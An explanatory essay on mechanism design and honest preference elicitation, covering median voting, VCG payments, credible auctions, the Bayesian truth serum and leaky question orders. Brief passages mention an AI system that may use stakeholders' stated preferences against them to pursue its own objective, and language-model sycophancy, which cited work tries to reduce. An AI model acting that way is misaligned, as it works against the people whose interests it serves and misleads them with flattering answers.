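No neighbour gains by misreporting how much lawn she wants. Someone who wants more than the median of 30 can move the result only by answering below 30, which makes it worse for her, and someone who wants less can move it only by answering above 30, with the same effect. A vague answer does no harm here either. If the neighbour who wants 60 says only "more than half", the result is still 30 wherever the organiser places her answer between 50 and 100.

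Averaging the two middle answers would bring back the incentive to lie. With answers of 10, 20, 30 and 90, the result would be 25, but the neighbour who wants 30 could make it 30 by reporting 40.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which people report only their ideal. An organiser can create other strategyproof rules by adding fixed ballots, called phantom voters, and taking the median of the real and phantom ballots together. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the garden gets a 40% lawn, which is also the mean when everyone exaggerates, but here nobody lies. With four phantoms at 0, the result is 10%, the lowest real answer. This rule might suit setting a limit on risk when nobody should have to accept more than their own limit.

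*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests using medians to give the public some control over AI. For example, before a company built software to filter job applications, the people affected would set the maximum level of bias allowed. Taking the median of their answers would limit the influence of extreme answers and strategic voting.

### When taking part backfires

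Staying silent can benefit voters under other common rules. An instant-runoff election repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those voters' next choices, until one option has a majority. Suppose four voters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. B drops out, its votes pass to C, and C beats A by seven to four. If two of A's supporters had stayed at home, A would have dropped out and B would have beaten C by five to four. Those two voters prefer B to C, so voting gave them a worse result. This is called the *no-show paradox*.

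Bachmann and colleagues argue that people who state their preferences to an AI system should never get a worse outcome than if they had stayed out. This is hard to guarantee because the system may use what people say against their interests to pursue its own main objective. Bachmann and colleagues propose running a system with and without each stakeholder's input and counting how often taking part does no harm. But the test measures outcomes against stated preferences, so it could mislead if those are false or incomplete.

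### Strength of feeling and linked issues

The median doesn't reflect how strongly people care. Suppose each percentage point between the result and a neighbour's ideal costs her $1 if she is one of the three who want the least lawn, and $5 if she is one of the other two. A result of 30 would cost the group $480, while 60 would cost $270. Asking the neighbours how much they care wouldn't help, since they could exaggerate without penalty unless the organiser can attach a payment to their answers.

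Taking the median of each issue separately can also fail. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes strategyproof rules for decisions that cover several issues, but these rules require *separable* preferences, meaning that what a person wants on one issue doesn't depend on the others.

Suppose the neighbours must also decide how many hours a month to employ a gardener. The one who wants a 60% lawn wants one hour for every five percentage points of lawn, so her ideal is 12 hours. The others want 4, 6, 10 and 14. If she reports 12, the median is 10 hours. But the lawn will be only 30%, so she would then want 6 hours, and she can get that by reporting 6. To know that 6 is the better report, she has to predict the vote on the lawn.

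The neighbours could settle the lawn first and then vote on the gardener. Nobody would then have a reason to lie in the second vote, but someone might lie in the first to influence the second. Bachmann and colleagues face a similar problem with AI systems, where stakeholders might choose both the measures a system must meet and the thresholds. They know of no work on deciding the two together.

Even with separable preferences, voting issue by issue can be wasteful, as Stanford's textbook notes. Suppose three neighbours vote separately on a bench, a pond and a swing. Each item is worth $300 to one of them and is a $100 nuisance to each of the others. Each item loses two votes to one, although building all three would leave every neighbour $100 better off.

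### Misreporting when honesty is best

People don't always tell the truth even when they can't gain by lying. The American programme that matches new doctors with hospitals is incentive compatible for practical purposes, and it prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 17% of applicants in a survey nonetheless said they had submitted an untruthful list. In an experiment that used the same method and paid medical students according to their results, 23% submitted an untruthful list.

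*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) found substantial misreporting under a strategyproof matching rule in several countries, and not only among doctors. Misreporting was associated with lower cognitive ability and with expecting stronger competition.

Survey answers can't show whether these people misunderstood the rule or had other reasons, such as pride. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, removed most of the other reasons by using cash prizes. Players in groups of four saw four prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, and each player knew her own priority score. In one version, they all submitted ranked lists, and then, in order of priority, each received the highest-ranked prize on her list that was still available. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. Honesty was the best strategy in both versions and should have led to the same result.

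| Games that didn't end as they would have if everyone had played their best strategy | Ranked lists | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| First five rounds | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Last five rounds | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Separate experiment with one round and prizes of up to $15 | 40% | 8% |

In the ten-round version, 29% of the lists were wrong, even though players only had to put sums of money in order. The most common mistake was swapping the two best prizes. Players still made mistakes when the stakes were higher. In the single-round experiment, players who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

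Li's explanation is that taking turns is *obviously strategyproof*, meaning that at the first point where honesty and a lie lead to different actions, the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of the lie. A player who picks the best remaining prize can see that no other choice would get her more. When players submit lists instead, an honest player might get only the third-best prize, while one who swaps the top two might get the second-best. Swapping never helps, but to see this a player has to compare the two lists case by case.

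Li found the same pattern in auctions. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid, that bid differed from the second-highest true value by an average of $8.04 in the first five rounds and $4.99 in the next five. In auctions where the price rose until only one bidder was left, the average differences were $3.19 and $1.77.

The median rule is strategyproof but not obviously strategyproof. If the other four neighbours all want 10, the one who wants 60 gets 10 when she answers honestly. If their answers are 10, 60, 60 and 90, she can report 70 and get 60. An honest answer would also have got her 60 in the second case, but only someone who thinks through that case separately will notice.

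### Explaining a rule to participants

Telling people that honesty is the best strategy doesn't always persuade them to be honest. The doctors' programme gives clear advice, and some applicants still don't follow it. They may have reason to be sceptical of such announcements. Li notes that Google's advertising materials appeared to imply that one of its auctions was strategyproof when it wasn't. Li's experiments gave players no advice, so they don't show how much a good explanation would have helped.

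An organiser should therefore explain why lying doesn't work. The organiser might tell the neighbours, "If the result is lower than you want, giving a higher number won't change it, and giving a lower one can only make it worse." The neighbours could then try different answers in a practice round with made-up numbers. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch) reports that learning depends largely on how feedback is presented, as well as on the information in it. It may help to show people what each of their other possible answers would have achieved, as well as the final result.

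A simpler procedure is even better where one exists. If the neighbours are dividing up vegetable plots, they can take turns choosing instead of submitting lists. Each can then see which plots are left and check that she gets the one she picks. Li proved that obviously strategyproof rules are exactly those an organiser can carry out when each participant can check only her own dealings with the organiser. With sealed answers, participants have to trust that the organiser counts honestly.

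### Manipulation by the organiser

A strategyproof rule doesn't stop the organiser from manipulating the result. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) identifies three decisions an organiser can exploit: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. The organiser can also try to change the values people hold. The table shows how someone who wants more lawn could use each method on the five neighbours.

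| What the organiser does | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the median honestly | 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 | 30 |
| Excludes two neighbours as newcomers | 30, 60, 90 | 60 |
| Offers no option below 40 | 40, 40, 40, 60, 90 | 40 |
| Persuades the middle neighbour to want 50 | 10, 20, 50, 60, 90 | 50 |
| Switches to the mean | 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 | 42 |
| Switches to halfway between the extremes | 10, 20, 30, 60, 90 | 50 |

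Baum points out that designers can survey the ethically defensible rules and choose the one most likely to give the result they want. An organiser who has already seen the answers can work out which rule gives that result. Fixing the rule before collecting answers removes that advantage but doesn't prevent an unfair list of participants or a biased set of options.

Changing people's values isn't always wrong. Baum considers education and open debate desirable, unlike disinformation or forced assimilation. When the result is the median answer, some people are much more worthwhile to persuade than others. Moving the middle neighbour's answer from 30 to 50 changes the result by 20 points, while moving another neighbour's from 90 to 40 changes nothing.

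Baum warns that designing a powerful AI system to follow the combined values of everyone alive would give a ruthless group a reason to kill people who disagreed with it. If AI systems also counted as members of society, someone could sway the result by making many copies of one that shared their views.

Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Baum disagrees, arguing that society's combined values can't settle who counts or how to count them, because those choices determine what the combined values are. A council has the same problem, because someone has to choose its members. But it can take the decision away from the organisation with the most to gain, and it is harder to rig if its members are drawn by lot before anyone answers.

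Publishing the answers without names would let anyone recalculate the result under other rules and see whether the choice of rule mattered. This is reasonably safe with thousands of participants, but five neighbours could probably work out who had asked for 90.

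## Paying for honest answers

The neighbours had no reliable way to show how much they cared about the lawn, because any of them could have exaggerated without penalty. An elicitor can discourage exaggeration by charging people for the effect their answers have on the decision. It can also pay them bonuses based on how their answers compare with other people's, whatever the decision. The right charges make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, while bonuses usually make it best only if the others are honest too.

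### The VCG mechanism

Three artists share a studio that has room for one more machine, and their landlord offers to install either a kiln or a loom. The kiln is worth $30 to Ana and nothing to the other two. The loom is worth $20 to Ben, $15 to Cy and nothing to Ana.

Under the VCG mechanism, the landlord asks all three for their values and installs the machine with the higher total. He then charges each artist the loss that their answer imposes on the others. In symbols, let *r*ⱼ(*x*) be the value that person *j* reports for option *x*, and let *x*\* be the option with the highest total. Person *i* pays

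max over *x* of Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*\*).

The first term is the most the others could have had if *i* had not taken part, and the second is what they get now. If everyone is honest, the loom wins by $35 to $30.

| | Others' best total without this person | Others' total with the loom | Pays | Gains after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $35 | $35 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | $30 | $15 | $15 | $5 |
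| Cy | $30 | $20 | $10 | $5 |

Suppose Ben tries to save money by saying the loom is worth only $14 to him. The total for the loom falls to $29, so the landlord installs the kiln and Ben loses his gain of $5. Any answer above $15 gets him the loom for the same $15, because his own answer never sets his price. This removes the incentive to free-ride that the four parties sharing a project had.

The proof covers every case. Person *i*'s payoff is the true value of the chosen option to them minus the payment:

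*v*ᵢ(*x*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*\*) − max over *x* of Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*).

The last term doesn't depend on *i*'s report, so *i* wants the option with the highest sum of *i*'s true value and the others' reported values. The mechanism picks the option with the highest sum of *reported* values, and if *i* reports truthfully the two sums are the same. This means *i* can't do better by lying, whether or not the others are honest, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

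A vague answer can cost someone else money without harming the person who gives it. If Ben says only that the loom is worth "at least $16" and the landlord counts it as $16, Ben still pays $15, but Cy's bill rises from $10 to $14.

A majority vote would also have chosen the loom, without charging anyone. The charges are useful when a minority cares more than the majority. If the kiln were worth $40 to Ana, she would lose the vote by two to one, but under VCG she would get the kiln, pay $35 and gain $5.

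The proof assumes that each artist knows what the machines are worth to them. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Efficient Auctions* (2000) studied buyers whose values depend partly on what other buyers know, for example because one of them has inspected the goods. They found a way to extend VCG to these cases if a single number can represent each buyer's information. If that information takes several numbers to represent, no auction is efficient in general.

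### Where the money goes

The landlord collects $25, most of the $35 that the loom is worth to the group. If he split it equally among the artists, they would again have an incentive to lie. If they all answered honestly, each would get a refund of $8.33. If Ana instead claimed that the kiln was worth $34, the loom would still win, but Ben would owe $19 and Cy $14, and Ana's refund would rise to $11.

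The money therefore has to go to someone whose answers don't affect the bills, such as a charity. The landlord is a worse choice because he runs the procedure and would profit from larger bills.

### Collusion

VCG protects against one person lying alone, but not against two who lie together. Suppose Ben and Cy each claim that the loom is worth $31. Either claim alone would now outweigh Ana's $30, so neither Ben nor Cy changes the result, and together they pay nothing instead of $25.

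Ben and Cy could do the same even if the loom were worth only $5 to each of them, and the group would then get a machine worth $10 instead of one worth $30. Cy could do it without Ben if he could register under two names and claim $31 under each.

The plan can go wrong if they underestimate how much Ana values the kiln. If it is worth $60 to her, two claims of $31 still win, but each of them pays $29 for a loom worth $20 to one and $15 to the other. They could protect themselves by claiming $1,000 each, which would cost them nothing unless Ana said more than $1,000. A cap on answers doesn't help much if Ana's value is below the cap. The organiser has to check identities and make it hard for participants to agree on their answers. Preventing such agreements is easier among thousands of strangers than among three people who share a studio.

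### Why bidders distrusted sealed second-price auctions

After an honest round, the landlord knows that Ben would have paid $20 for something that cost him $15. He could use this when the rent is due for renewal. He could also use it at once, by telling Ben and Cy that Ana valued the kiln at $34. He would then collect $33 instead of $25, and each of them would see only a bill that looked reasonable.

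Vickrey's auction, the simplest case of VCG, has the same weakness. Ausubel and Milgrom write that economists largely ignored it for a decade and that practical uses were "rare at best" even after they took it up. Rothkopf and colleagues blamed fear of cheating and reasons not to bid honestly, but sellers also had little to gain from switching. In Vickrey's basic model, his auction raises the same average revenue as an ordinary one in which the highest bidder pays their own bid.

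The fear of cheating was reasonable. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions by mail. He admitted he had charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was well above the second-highest bid. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. Neither the buyer nor the website selling the space could see enough data to notice.

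### Auctioneers with no reason to cheat

Akbarpour and Li set out to define an auction in which bidders don't have to trust the auctioneer. They assume that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone, and that bidders see only whether they won and what they paid. A departure from the rules is *safe* if what each bidder sees could also have happened had the auctioneer followed the rules. For example, if someone wins a second-price auction with a bid of $100, the auctioneer can safely charge $99 even if the next-highest bid was lower, because the winner can't rule out that another bidder offered $99. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure.

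An auction in which the winner pays their own bid is credible, because the winner would notice any other price. But it isn't strategyproof, since an honest bid leaves the winner with no profit.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, is both credible and strategyproof. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the last rival drops out at $80. The auctioneer could pretend that the rival was still bidding and push the price to $85. But the auctioneer knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between $80 and $100, so there is a one-in-four chance that the bidder will quit and the item will go unsold. The trick would bring in $63.75 on average, compared with a certain $80. In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer has already read the winner's bid and can raise the price without risking the sale.

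Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction designed to maximise revenue can have any two, but not all three, of these properties: a single round of sealed bids, strategyproofness and credibility. The result applies when bidders know their own values, those values are independent, and only the winner pays. It also limits the use of the revelation principle, because a mechanism that asks people for their types gives the auctioneer too much information to be both strategyproof and credible. An ascending auction can be both.

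Which property to give up depends on the setting. Some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, so they can't use many rounds. Inexperienced bidders benefit most from strategyproofness. Credibility matters more when participants don't know one another or want their bids kept private, because they can't exchange information afterwards.

These results don't cover decisions for a whole group, such as the landlord's, but he could still make cheating less profitable or easier to detect. He could send the payments to charity, or have someone with no interest in the money collect the answers. Publishing all three answers would let each artist check the bills, but it would also reveal to everyone what Ben was willing to pay.

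### Learning costs from comparisons

VCG asks people to put a price on every option, which many of them can't do. A household may not know how many dollars would make up for a colder bedroom, but can easily say whether it would rather turn down the heat in the bedroom or the kitchen. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) combines such comparisons with VCG payments. Its main example is an electricity grid that pays households to adjust their heating or cooling when power is short.

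The grid operator first chooses the comparisons that will reveal most about each household's costs. It assumes that a household usually picks the option it prefers but sometimes makes a mistake, and that mistakes are more common when the options are close. If one option is better by *u*, the household picks it with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), which is 73% when *u* is 1. The operator then finds the costs that best fit the answers and uses them to work out the cheapest way to get the power it needs and to calculate each household's payment under the VCG formula.

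Because these estimates contain errors, the mechanism is only approximately strategyproof. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit on what a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of comparisons per household, so asking four times as many questions halves the limit. An honest household can lose by taking part, but by no more than the same amount. The total cost to all households exceeds the minimum by at most that amount multiplied by roughly the number of households. These limits hold with high probability.

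If the grid needs help repeatedly, the operator can alternate between asking questions and using what it has learned. During question rounds, households receive a fixed payment that their answers can't affect. The most a household can gain by lying over *T* rounds then grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), so the average gain per round approaches zero.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Landolt and colleagues had one household overstate its costs. If the operator paid households what they appeared to ask for, the lie raised the household's payoff by up to 0.22. With VCG payments, the largest gain was 0.03. The simulated households all behaved as the model assumes, and real ones would probably not answer 1,000 questions. Repeating a few comparisons many times would not help much either, because the model treats each answer as an independent draw, but a person who remembers her last answer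 is likely to repeat it.

The operator chooses all its comparisons in advance. Choosing each one based on earlier answers would save time, but it could give people a reason to lie. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe experiments in which a participant chooses between a gamble and a sure amount that rises until she accepts it. Suppose the gamble is a coin flip for $1, the sure amount rises in steps of 10 cents, and the experimenter then carries out one of her choices at random. A participant who cares only about her average winnings prefers 60 cents to the gamble, but accepting it gives her 51.7 cents on average, while holding out for 70 cents gives her 52.9.

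Echenique and Prasad found two solutions for experiments of this kind. Under fairly mild assumptions, the experimenter can use the amount a participant accepts to work out what she would have accepted if she had been honest. The experimenter can also make the payment depend only on the final choice, in a way that makes honesty the participant's best strategy. The experimenter can then safely find her true price quickly by repeatedly halving the range in which it could fall.

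### Scoring one answer against others

Charges of this kind have to be tied to a decision. A researcher who asks about drinking habits has nothing to sell and can't check the answers, but can compare one person's answer with other people's.

The simplest method pays two people if their answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and explains that this one encourages people to give the answer they expect from others. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the full name.

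*Peer prediction* rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. Suppose a journal knows that reviewers like 20% of the papers they read. A reviewer who likes a paper has evidence that it is good, so the chance that a second reviewer will like it too is above 20%. The journal converts the first reviewer's verdict into a forecast of the second's and pays the first reviewer according to the forecast's accuracy. If the second reviewer is honest, the first does best by being honest too. But the journal has to know in advance how common each verdict is and how one verdict changes the odds of another, and it rarely knows either.

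### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to get this information from the participants themselves. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. A person who chooses answer *k* gets the score

ln(*x*ₖ/*ȳ*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who chose answer *k*, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The person's own prediction for each answer *j* is *y*ⱼ, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

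The first part, the *information score*, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a city asks residents whether they would use a night bus. If 40% say yes but the average prediction was 25%, each yes has an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the average prediction for no was 75%, each no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction.

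Rewarding surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose all the residents believe that their city is equally likely to be keen, where 60% would use the bus, or cool, where 20% would. A resident who would use it now thinks it 75% likely that the city is keen, and predicts that 50% will say yes. One who wouldn't use it predicts 33%. The average prediction is therefore below 50%, so the first resident expects yes to be surprisingly common. The table shows the average information score each resident can expect if everyone else is honest.

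| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the bus | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Wouldn't use the bus | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth. The method doesn't favour popular answers as such. In a cool city, only 20% say yes, and an honest no scores well because people expected fewer noes.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's score to train language models to be less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The paper calculates the score over 64 responses at a time.

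Honesty is an equilibrium here, but there are others. If every resident said the opposite of what they thought and adjusted their predictions to match, they would all get the same scores as if they had been honest. They could also agree to say no and predict that everyone would, without considering the bus question. Each would then score zero, which is also the average for an honest group when *α* is 1. The method also assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the population, but Lehmann points to data showing that they often don't.

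### Tests of the truth serum

Most experiments haven't explained the formula to participants. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) told some participants that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third would get a bonus. Participants then flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reports from the about 2,000 people who got no such message and 47% from the about 1,800 who did.

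In a similar experiment with dice, the message again made the reports more honest. A third group could see the score for each possible answer as they chose. Their reports of individual rolls were slightly closer to honest ones, but the difference was not significant. The message seems to have caused most of the increase in honesty, and a false message might have worked as well.

Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to an old technique in which psychologists pretended to connect people to a lie detector. It has a fairly good record. In one experiment he reviews, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. Others, asked about a hypothetical donation, said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they had been told that honesty would maximise their pay. In another experiment, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the same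 message reduced the second figure only to 66%.

The message that honesty will earn people the most may also be untrue. An elicitor can't promise this, because earnings depend on what everyone else does, and Lehmann cites a study in which honesty didn't earn the most. People who discover that the message was untrue may distrust the next survey.

There is less evidence about the scores themselves. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants got no explanation of their scores but saw them after each question about which names they recognised. Over time, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names.

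Two registered reports, whose methods reviewers approved before the researchers collected data, were less encouraging. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) failed to replicate an earlier finding that the truth serum changed people's answers. It also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers can influence one's own, so the procedure may alter what it is meant to measure.

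Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with socially undesirable statements. They expected the truth serum to increase agreement, because people tend to hide such views, but it reduced agreement. Paying one group part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, made no significant difference. Researchers who study sensitive subjects commonly assume that more agreement means more honesty, though it isn't proof. On that assumption, the truth serum made answers less honest.

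Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on such methods in science, policy or business. He advises against them whenever the elicitor can check answers, even occasionally. If an answer might be checked and the reward depends on the check, honesty is the respondent's best strategy whatever other people do. For example, a survey about donations could carry out one in every hundred answers.

### Paying people to find out what they want

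The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they think, but it doesn't necessarily give them a reason to think harder. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) designed a mechanism for people who don't yet know what something is worth to them and would have to spend time or money finding out.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism is a standard way to learn what one person would pay for something. She names her highest price, and then the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is below hers, she buys at the drawn price. As in a Vickrey auction, her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she should name her true limit.

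Suppose a company wants to know what people will pay for a new kitchen appliance once they are used to it. The average person will value it at either $20 or $60, depending on how well it works, and both are equally likely. Participants can find out which by spending an evening cooking with it. If none of them thinks it's worth the evening, they will all honestly answer about $40. The average answer will then be about $20 too high or too low, however many people the company asks.

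Camara and colleagues add a first stage in which each participant predicts the average price the group will name, and the company pays a large bonus for accuracy. If the others try the appliance, their average will be near $20 or $60, so a prediction of $40 is sure to be far off. A participant can predict much better by trying the appliance first, which also teaches her what it is worth to her. She then has every reason to name that price in the second stage.

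People may still make mistakes about their own values, but the bonus encourages them to keep learning until one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's. In a large group, unrelated mistakes cancel out, so the average answer comes close to the true average.

In another, worse equilibrium, nobody tries the appliance. Everyone predicts an average of $40 and names about $40, and trying the appliance wouldn't help anyone predict the average better. Camara and colleagues proved that, even in such cases, the company's estimate is at least as good as if it had already known the participants' shared beliefs. The ordinary BDM mechanism can do worse than that even in its best equilibrium.

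Their guarantee applies to the average value. They also proved that no mechanism can offer the same protection for some other figures a company might want, such as how many people would buy at $50 or which price would bring in the most revenue. The results assume that the company can recruit as many people and pay as much as it likes.

The same idea can encourage voters to study the options. In the simple version, citizens bet on the margin of victory, with generous rewards for accuracy, and then vote by majority rule. This version needs stronger assumptions than the more general one. In a good equilibrium of the general version, the group nearly always chooses the option with the higher total value, and in a bad one it does about as well as if someone had chosen using only what was known at the start.

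Betting on a result also gives people a reason to bring it about. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines when researchers can pay people to report their beliefs about a choice without distorting the choice. For example, if a test offers a bonus for correctly stating how likely an answer is to be right, a student can earn it by choosing an answer she knows is wrong and reporting that it has no chance of being right. In a committee of five, a member who has bet on a four-to-one result might vote against her own preference to win the bet, whereas one voter among thousands has almost no chance of changing the result.

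### When scoring fails

Collusion is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and were less honest than people who received a fixed fee. The game made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the fixed fee. Later designs make honesty the most profitable equilibrium, but they generally require each person to answer several questions. An elicitor can also ask people only once and not show them their scores.

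The truth serum is less reliable in small groups because one person's answer can substantially change how common that answer is. Suppose the average prediction for some odd answer is 5%, and only one person gives it. In a group of five, the answer's share is 20% and she gets an information score of ln 4, or 1.39, whether or not she means it. In a group of 1,000, its share is 0.1% and she scores −3.91. Lehmann lists versions that work with as few as three people, although the first of them handled only questions with two possible answers.

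The hardest case to fix is when people care more about the decision than about the bonus. Most of these methods assume that participants don't care what the elicitor does with their answers. Suppose the city pays $10 for each point of information score. A resident who would use the night bus then loses about $3.04 on average by saying no. If she fears that a yes will raise the chance of a $50 tax by ten percentage points, saying no is worth $5 to her, and she will lie. The city would have to pay about $16.50 a point to keep her honest.

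A large enough bonus works here because the question has only two answers, so she can't lie by just a little. No budget was large enough for the experts who advised on flood barriers, since each could distort an estimate slightly at almost no cost. Reducing each person's influence is often cheaper than raising the bonus. If 10,000 residents answer and her answer changes the chance of the tax by only a hundredth of a percentage point, lying is worth half a cent to her, and the original $10 a point is more than enough.

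## Limiting what the questions and the outcome reveal

Bonuses and charges can make lying unprofitable, but they don't help someone who worries about who will learn the truth. An elicitor can reduce that worry by asking for less and by publishing a result that reveals little about any one person. But a short series of questions can let one participant infer what another said, and people have little reason to answer carefully when their own answers hardly affect the result.

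### Asking only what is needed

A group can often reach a decision before everyone has answered in full. If three of five committee members have already voted for A over B, the other two don't need to vote. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Vote Elicitation* that stopping early spares people the work of forming and stating opinions, and keeps some of those opinions private.

Finding the shortest series of questions can be difficult. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the smallest set of ballots that settles the result is NP-hard for several common voting rules, including Borda scoring, even if the elicitor has correctly guessed how everyone will vote. In an instant-runoff election, it can be hard even to tell whether the result is settled. Practical methods don't have to find the shortest series, and some need less than half of the full rankings.

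### How the order of questions gives answers away

The following scheduling problem is adapted from one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples. An assistant has to arrange a meeting between Ines and Jo on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. It picks the day with the most acceptances and breaks ties at random. Monday is worth 1 to Jo, Tuesday 0.75 and Wednesday nothing. An honest participant accepts every day worth at least 0.5 to her, so Jo would accept Monday and Tuesday if she were honest. She knows that Ines will accept Tuesday and either Monday or Wednesday, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. The table shows Jo's average payoff.

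| What Ines accepts | Jo accepts Monday and Tuesday (honest) | Jo accepts only Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.88 | 1 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Jo does best by being honest if she knows nothing about Ines's answers. To ask as few questions as possible, the assistant starts by asking Ines about Monday. It then asks Jo about Monday first if Ines accepted, or about Tuesday first if Ines refused. This plan takes four or five questions instead of six, and no plan takes fewer on average. But it also lets Jo work out what Ines said. If the assistant asks her about Monday first, she knows that Ines accepted Monday, and she can secure Monday by refusing Tuesday.

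Conitzer and Sandholm call a plan *nondivulging* if the next question to each person depends only on her own earlier answers. Other people's answers may determine whether she gets another question, but not what it is. Jo could then decide in advance how to answer every question she might get, which amounts to filling in a complete form. A nondivulging plan therefore creates no opportunities for manipulation that a form wouldn't, provided Jo learns nothing except the questions she is asked. In this example, the assistant could always ask Jo about Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Monday, and it would still need only four or five questions. In other cases, the restriction makes the process longer.

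The timing of a question can also reveal how others voted. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, the elicitor asks each voter for a complete ballot, and asks one voter last only if the other two have voted in a particular way. If she knows that she is last, she knows how they voted, which gives her a reason to lie. Conitzer and Sandholm think it would be difficult to hide her position, because she can at least see when the question arrives.

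### How often voters can exploit the leaks

*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) simulates elections in which a voting centre runs a Borda count by repeatedly asking one voter at a time which of two options she prefers. Before each question, the centre tells her which options can still win. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, but A can no longer win. If the centre asks her to compare A and B, she can help B beat C by claiming to prefer B. The simulated voters lie whenever a lie might help them, can't hurt them and doesn't contradict their earlier answers.

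The simulations used real people's rankings of sushi, T-shirts and courses. On average, voters lied in only 0.3% to 0.5% of their answers. But when the centre chose its questions at random, the method most affected by lying, these lies changed the winner in 9% to 16% of elections, depending on the data. Naamani-Dery and colleagues consider this a small effect, but a hiring committee might find it unacceptable to pick the wrong candidate one time in ten. Real voters might take risks that the simulated ones avoided, or might never notice that they could gain by lying.

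The centre can reduce manipulation by asking, whenever possible, only about pairs of options that can both still win, because a cautious voter cannot safely lie about those pairs. Naamani-Dery and colleagues warn that this can require more questions, although with randomly chosen questions it required fewer in three of the four data sets. A simpler approach is not to tell voters which options can still win, but they may work this out by talking to one another.

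### When an AI system should ask and when it should guess

AI systems often guess what users leave out. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan model a system that knows how preferences vary across the population and must decide how many questions to ask a user before guessing the rest.

Suppose an AI travel planner has to make ten yes-or-no choices for each user. Nine users in ten belong to a majority that wants "yes" on an average of nine choices, and the rest belong to a minority that wants "no" on an average of nine. If the planner asks nothing, its best guess is "yes" every time, which is right on nine choices for the average majority user but only one for the average minority user.

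Even a question that always revealed the user's group would add only 0.9 correct choices on average. If answering a question burdens the user as much as one wrong choice, as in Park and colleagues' model, the planner shouldn't ask. But a minority user would have gained about eight correct choices from that question. A system that maximises average satisfaction can therefore serve a minority badly just by skipping questions to save users' time.

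Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test how many questions a system should ask. The system had to identify each person's two favourite kinds, and the penalty for each question was 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average satisfaction. As the researchers gave more weight to the people the system served worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

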